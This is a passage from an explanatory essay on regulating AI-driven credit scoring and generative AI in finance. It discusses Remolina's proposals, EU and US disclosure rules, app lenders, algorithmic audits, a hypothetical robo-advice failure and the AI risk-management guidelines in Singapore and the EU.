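For Ana, a suitable explanation might be that the lender would have approved her if her deposits had arrived monthly. She could understand this, but she could not confirm it without something like the expert's list, which the Vienna court had believed was the only way to check the firm's account. The CJEU's treatment of trade secrets partly addresses this problem. A firm that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access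 whenever a trade secret is at stake. An official with enough time and skill can therefore check the explanation for Ana.

The two cases also suggest that secrecy is a weaker objection to Remolina's proposal than to fuller disclosure. SCHUFA was willing to reveal the score but not the weights. In the Singapore case, HSBC claimed that disclosing the hidden fields would harm its competitive position. The deputy commissioner, who had read the fields, did not think they would let anyone reconstruct the bank's method. He or she also rejected the argument that answering the request was too burdensome. HSBC won because of the exemption for opinion data, which a legislature could remove without exposing anyone's model.

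Where it applies, EU law now offers reasons and, often, a way to contest the decision, in addition to the right to know. But a lender whose staff seriously weigh a score alongside other evidence may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The GDPR also provides compensation for damage caused by an infringement, but counting Ana's income by month may be poor judgment without being an infringement.

Enforcement is also slow. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK won a final decision in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU ruled in February 2025. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a small loan, and Ana's loan would have been due years earlier.

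### American notices and the choice of reasons

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Telling an applicant only that she fell short of the required score is not enough. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so the European argument over what counts as solely automated does not arise. If the lender used a credit bureau's score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose that score, and the applicant can dispute errors in the bureau's file.

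Ana might receive a notice citing "temporary or irregular employment", one of the reasons on the regulation's sample form. That would alert her to the problem, but the official commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. She might never discover that the lender had counted by month. She also has no general right to see the lender's other inferences about her or to make the lender reconsider. American law requires lenders to give reasons, which Remolina's proposal leaves vague, but it provides only part of the access to inferences that she asked for.

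A lender can give a true reason that doesn't help the applicant. Suppose Ana has a short credit history as well as the problem with her income, and the model estimates her risk at 20% with either problem alone but 28% with both. Fixing either would bring her below the 25% limit, so the lender could honestly name either as the reason. If it names her income, she can send her client's contract tomorrow, but if it names her credit history, she may wait for years.

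Worse, the stated reason may be wrong. Lenders often explain a complex model with a simpler calculation that approximates it, and the two can give different results. Ana can't test the explanation herself, but a supervisor could do so by changing the stated factor in a sample of files and running the real model again. If the applications are still refused, the explanation is at best incomplete.

Lenders may object that detailed reasons encourage applicants to game their scores. Someone who learns that uneven deposits lower a score could smooth them by moving money between accounts, without becoming more likely to repay. This worry is fair for alternative data that people can change easily, but less so where the change lowers the actual risk, as paying off old debts does. Disclosing the inferences drawn about one person after a decision also reveals less than publishing the model, although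 applicants could compare their letters. And if Ana could pass just by asking her client to pay monthly, the lender should ask whether it was measuring instability well.

### Information that people can use

Remolina has written sceptically about disclosure. In *Regulatory approaches to consumer protection in the financial sector and beyond*, Remolina, Gurrea-Martinez and colleagues (2020) argue that consent has become more a safe harbour for companies than a protection for consumers. They cite a Deloitte survey of 2,000 consumers in which 91% accepted legal terms without reading them. A journal version followed in 2024, according to the curriculum vitae from Singapore Management University.

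The paper considers "smart disclosure", which means releasing complex information promptly in standard formats that software can read. If this were applied to the right to know, Ana could receive a file containing her label and the calculation behind it, and a debt charity's software might check the file for her. Remolina and her co-authors see benefits but warn that websites interpreting the data may hide their own commissions, and that regulators may relax enforcement once consumers seem better informed.

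Their evidence on unread terms only partly applies to refusals. People skim terms when they want to get on with a purchase, whereas Ana has a strong reason to read a letter refusing her a loan. But she may be reading it under financial stress. In research described by Oxford Law Blogs, prominent disclosures appeared to reduce errors, but among the most financially stressed participants they were also associated with worse performance on a later mental task.

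The paper advises governments to use smart disclosure mainly in countries without reliable regulators, courts and other remedies after the fact, because people there need to protect themselves in advance. Yet it also says that smart disclosure needs qualified judges and regulators to work. The right to know has the same weakness, since a consumer who can prove that an inference is wrong still needs someone to make the lender correct it. If nobody will, Ana could take her client's contract to another lender, though this may not help if that lender buys its labels from the same firm.

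## Who answers for an automated decision under financial regulation

A financial regulator can often make a lender correct a bad inference without going to court, because banks and many other financial firms need its licence to do business. Before granting a licence, the regulator can examine a firm's owners, its money and its systems for controlling risk. Afterwards it can restrict or withdraw the licence.

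Powers differ between countries, but regulators can usually hold boards and senior managers responsible for how a firm is run. They also enforce firms' conduct duties, such as checking that a borrower can afford a loan or that an investment suits the buyer. Their inspectors can demand records without waiting for a complaint. If they find a breach, the regulator may fine the firm, order it to compensate customers or ban a manager from the industry.

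These powers don't depend on a special law about AI. If a bank's model misreads the market trader's phone records, the refusal is still the bank's decision, and its board is responsible for the model much as it would be for a careless loan officer. Remolina objects that the powers don't reach far enough, because the lender may not need a licence, the standard for its model may be only a recommendation, or the company that understands the model may be a supplier the regulator cannot inspect.

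### Lenders outside the rules

In the abstract of the 2022 paper, which Public Citizen reproduces, Remolina finds the approaches of all eight jurisdictions inadequate. The abstract gives no separate finding for any of them, so it isn't clear whether Kenya falls short for the same reasons as the United Kingdom. According to SMU City Perspectives, most jurisdictions don't prescribe what fairness in AI requires, which leaves lenders to decide. The European Commission had proposed classing credit scoring as high-risk, with compliance duties and penalties, but according to The Regulatory Review, Remolina thought steps of this kind also fell short.

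The comparison is also out of date. Kenyan regulations that took effect in March 2022, the month the paper first appeared, require digital lenders to get a licence from the central bank, and the EU's proposal became law in 2024.

Online lenders in the United States must obey fair-lending laws, but oversight has gaps and too little is known about whether these lenders discriminate, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Algorithmic Transparency Requirements for Lending Platforms Using Automated Decision Systems*. Extending the law to them would achieve little there unless someone also inspected them.

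### Equal rules and predatory lending

Suppose a country caps bank interest at 36% a year but exempts app lenders. A bank could charge at most $1.38 for lending $100 for two weeks. An app lender charges $15 for the same loan, or about 390% a year. A borrower who can't repay and renews the loan every two weeks will have paid $150 in fees after 20 weeks and will still owe the $100. The app lender's advantage over the bank comes from the gap in the law, which is what Remolina means by regulatory arbitrage.

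Alternative data can make this worse. The app might detect from her phone data that she runs short of money before payday and send her an offer that evening. Remolina worries that new competitors will use their large data networks to target people at risk, The Regulatory Review reports. According to SMU City Perspectives, financially excluded and less tech-savvy borrowers are especially exposed to cycles of dependency because the loans are easy to get even when they are hard to pay back.

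Outcome testing might not catch this lender. A borrower who renews ten times has not defaulted, so the model may rate her an excellent customer. If the app exploits desperate people in every group equally, comparing the groups will reveal no disparity. Equal rules would therefore need to include a duty to check affordability, and probably a limit on renewals. Remolina calls for responsible-lending frameworks, though the published accounts don't include details of what these should contain.

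They are also vague about what "equal" means. Applying every banking rule to every lender would make little sense, because banks must hold capital partly to protect depositors, and an app that lends its investors' money has none. The sensible reading is that all lenders should owe borrowers the same duties, including the periodic tests. Under that reading, banks would also find it harder to use "a level playing field" to burden their competitors, since each rule would have to protect borrowers to justify its cost.

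### The cost to small lenders

Even good rules can cost small lenders far more than large ones, relative to their size. If an annual model test costs $50,000 for every lender, that is 0.01% of lending for a bank that lends $500 million a year, but 10% for a lender that makes 1,000 loans of $500. The small lender would have to raise its charges steeply or close, and its customers may be people whom the banks refuse.

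This is the best objection to the proposal, but the published accounts contain no estimate of how many lenders would leave or how many borrowers would lose access. Evidence for the benefits of new scoring methods is also limited. Remolina (2025), in *Mapping GenAI regulation in finance and bridging the gaps*, writes that Zest AI's models raised approvals among historically underserved groups by 15–20%, but she cites an announcement by one of Zest AI's business partners, and more approvals are a benefit only if the borrowers can repay.

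A regulator could require less paperwork for models that can do less harm. But exempting lenders just because they are small would be a mistake, since a borrower who keeps renewing her loan is no better off because her lender is small.

Sharing the testing might help more. Remolina points out that smaller institutions lack the resources to develop AI models in-house, so many will buy them. If 40 lenders use the same supplier's model, a shared $50,000 test costs each of them $1,250. Each lender would still have to check the results for its own customers, who may differ from other lenders' customers, but it would not have to examine the whole model. This would only work if someone could make the supplier open its model to testers.

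### Generative AI and false financial information

Remolina's later work deals more with suppliers because of generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. In *Generative AI in finance* (Remolina Leon, 2024), she argues that the debate about the risks of generative AI must be specific to the sector and context. She points out that generating financial advice has different implications for society from generating a picture of a turtle.

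The 2025 article, which compares the United States, the EU, Singapore and China, applies the same reasoning within finance. A system that detects fraud poses no immediate risk to financial stability, while one that trades automatically might. Remolina objects that general AI laws don't account for such differences and that rules are fragmented between countries and between regulators. Both objections could be met if countries agreed on common rules written for finance, which is roughly what she recommends, along with ways to enforce them.

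Remolina calls incorrect or misleading output in this field "financial hallucination". A lender can later compare the number a credit model produces with repayments, but a chatbot might invent a guarantee or leave out a fee, in wording that nobody anticipated, and the customer may act on it before anyone notices. She argues that Veritas, Singapore's set of fairness tests for finance, was a poor fit for this problem because its designers had predictive models in mind.

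Many financial firms may also build on models from the same few companies. Remolina warns that many of these companies are outside financial regulators' authority, so a regulator could find the same fault in several banks but have no power over the company that caused it.

In some cases there is no supplier to hold responsible. Remolina mentions an employee of a Hong Kong-based firm who transferred $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the chief financial officer. Licensing more AI suppliers wouldn't stop fraudsters from using whatever tools they can find. She suggests that regulators instead reconsider how financial institutions and consumers share the losses when criminals trick someone into authorising a payment.

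### What an algorithmic audit can do

In an algorithmic audit, a firm or an outsider examines the firm's AI system against stated criteria. For a credit model, an auditor might trace where the data came from, rerun the model on past applications and compare its predictions with repayments. The auditor might also check who approved the model and whether staff ever overrule it.

In the credit-scoring data from Remolina's 2025 slides, being male raised the likelihood of default by 1.23% on average, holding other variables constant. Removing gender from the model changed the weight on education, because the two were correlated. An auditor who only confirmed that the lender had dropped gender would have missed this change.

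Singapore has several tools for such work. In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for AI in finance. Veritas provides methods for assessing a system against these principles, and open-source software that calculates fairness measures and connects to a firm's own systems. AI Verify, launched in 2022, combines standardised technical tests with a checklist that firms use to assess their own processes, and Project Moonshot extends this kind of testing to generative AI. Project MindForge began with a framework for generative AI risks in finance, such as bias and cyber security. Its recommendations include keeping a person involved in decisions and investigating AI systems bought from outside suppliers.

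These tools can reveal a fault, but they don't give anyone the power to order a fix. After a bad result, managers can fix the model or file the report without acting on it. A supervisor could insist on a fix, but only if the supervisor sees the report and can point to a rule that the model breaks.

Remolina's opinion of the voluntary tools has improved since 2022, when she objected that broad principles were hard to put into practice. But in the auditing article she still wants enforceable frameworks, and she doubts that Singapore's approach would transfer easily to larger or more fragmented jurisdictions.

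Calling MAS's recommendations "voluntary" may also understate their force in Singapore. In a footnote to the 2025 article on generative AI, Remolina mentions that the industry there is expected to comply with them. A bank has good reason to follow advice from the authority that licenses it, but a lender outside that authority's supervision has much less.

### A case of unsuitable advice

Remolina has written much less about robo-advice, in which software recommends investments without a human adviser's direct involvement. In her slides, she lists robo-advisers and algorithmic credit scoring as uses of AI that can have their own binding rules, and asks whether to revisit the existing rules on digital advice.

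Paterson, Miller and Lyons (2023) explain in *Demystifying Consumer-Facing Fintech* that customers seeking automated investment advice usually start with a questionnaire about their goals and willingness to take risks. The software turns the answers into a profile and matches it with one of the firm's portfolios. When they wrote, most of these systems followed hand-coded rules. Regulators in Australia, the United Kingdom, the EU and the United States had confirmed that existing duties apply to this advice. These duties commonly include acting in the client's best interests and giving suitable advice, but it was uncertain whether sorting customers into broad categories satisfies a duty to give personal advice.

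This invented case extends Remolina's argument beyond what she has written. Rosa has $40,000, which she will need in two years to pay off her mortgage. She consults a licensed firm whose chatbot runs on a generative model from an outside supplier. The chatbot records her two years as twenty, so the matching software recommends a fund invested entirely in shares. When Rosa asks whether she could lose money, the chatbot wrongly replies that the firm guarantees her capital. The fund falls by 30%, and she loses $12,000.

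Rosa answered the questions correctly. The firm might argue that she should have checked the summary of her answers, and that would be fair if the chatbot had displayed "20 years" and asked her to confirm it. But people often use these tools because they lack financial skills, as Paterson and colleagues point out, so a customer's click is weak evidence that the advice was sound. Rosa's click would be even weaker evidence because she had also received a false guarantee.

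The firm bears the most responsibility because it holds the licence, chose the supplier and gave the advice. It could also have compared the chatbot's summaries with customers' answers or blocked any promise of a guarantee. Regulators expect someone at such a firm to understand the technology and be able to review its advice, so if nobody there could, the firm had already failed before Rosa logged in.

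The supplier has no contract with Rosa and may have no financial licence. Suppose the same fault costs 300 customers an average of $12,000 each, or $3.6 million in total, and the supplier's contract with the firm caps its liability at one year's fees of $50,000. The supplier would then cover about 1.4% of the losses, though it may be the only company able to repair the model. The firm might go bankrupt before compensating everyone.

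Remolina leaves open how vendors and financial institutions should share responsibility, so the suggestions here are editorial. One reasonable solution would be to make the institution compensate customers first, require it to carry enough insurance to do so, and let it recover a realistic share from the vendor. The regulator could also forbid licensed institutions to buy a model unless the contract lets inspectors examine it.

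### The rules in late 2026

Singapore has gone furthest towards rules specific to AI in finance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management on 13 November 2025 and finalised them on 7 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction). Institutions are expected to meet the guidelines on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff and technical capability by 7 October 2028.

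Under the guidelines, boards and senior managers should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026). Institutions will also be accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). If Rosa's adviser were in Singapore, it could not avoid accountability by blaming its supplier.

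MAS published a toolkit in March 2026 that provides some of the practical detail. It grew out of MindForge and includes a handbook and case studies from financial institutions. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes guidance on identifying where a firm uses AI, keeping an inventory of those uses, judging how much each one matters and applying controls from development onwards. A regulator could use such inventories to find out which firms depend on the same supplier.

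The guidelines narrow the supplier gap by making the institution responsible for what it buys, though they don't bring the supplier under MAS's supervision. They also go beyond voluntary tools because they set out what supervisors expect. Breaching MAS guidelines is not in itself an offence, but it can count against a firm when MAS assesses its risks. The gap remains for lenders outside MAS's supervision, such as Singapore's licensed moneylenders, who answer to the Ministry of Law.

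MAS accommodates small firms, at least in principle. Tan reports that respondents to its consultation strongly supported a risk-proportionate approach, and that institutions are to work out how best to meet the expectations given the nature and scale of their AI use. This keeps costs down, but it also lets a firm make the first judgment about how risky its own model is.

The EU AI Act covers more companies. It classes assessing individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk and places binding duties on both the suppliers of such systems and the lenders that use them, whether or not they are banks. On paper, this replaces voluntary principles with law and closes much of the gap for unlicensed lenders and suppliers. But the high-risk list does not include scoring a company for a business loan. It also leaves out robo-advice, so Rosa would have to rely mainly on existing rules about investment advice.

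Remolina still considers the Act too general for finance. She also repeats criticism that it relies too heavily on companies certifying themselves and provides weak oversight. Her criticism is plausible, but there is little experience to test it against. These high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, so even on that timetable they would have applied for only a few months by late 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring until as late as December 2027.

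In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance telling banks to have their models checked independently, including models they had bought. This made banks answer for their suppliers' work long before generative AI, but it did not cover non-bank lenders. In 2026, the federal banking agencies excluded agentic AI from their guidance, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, while attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction. The exclusion need not affect an ordinary credit-scoring model. But a bank that lets an AI agent gather an applicant's documents, question her and recommend a decision now has less guidance on checking the agent than on checking the scoring formula.
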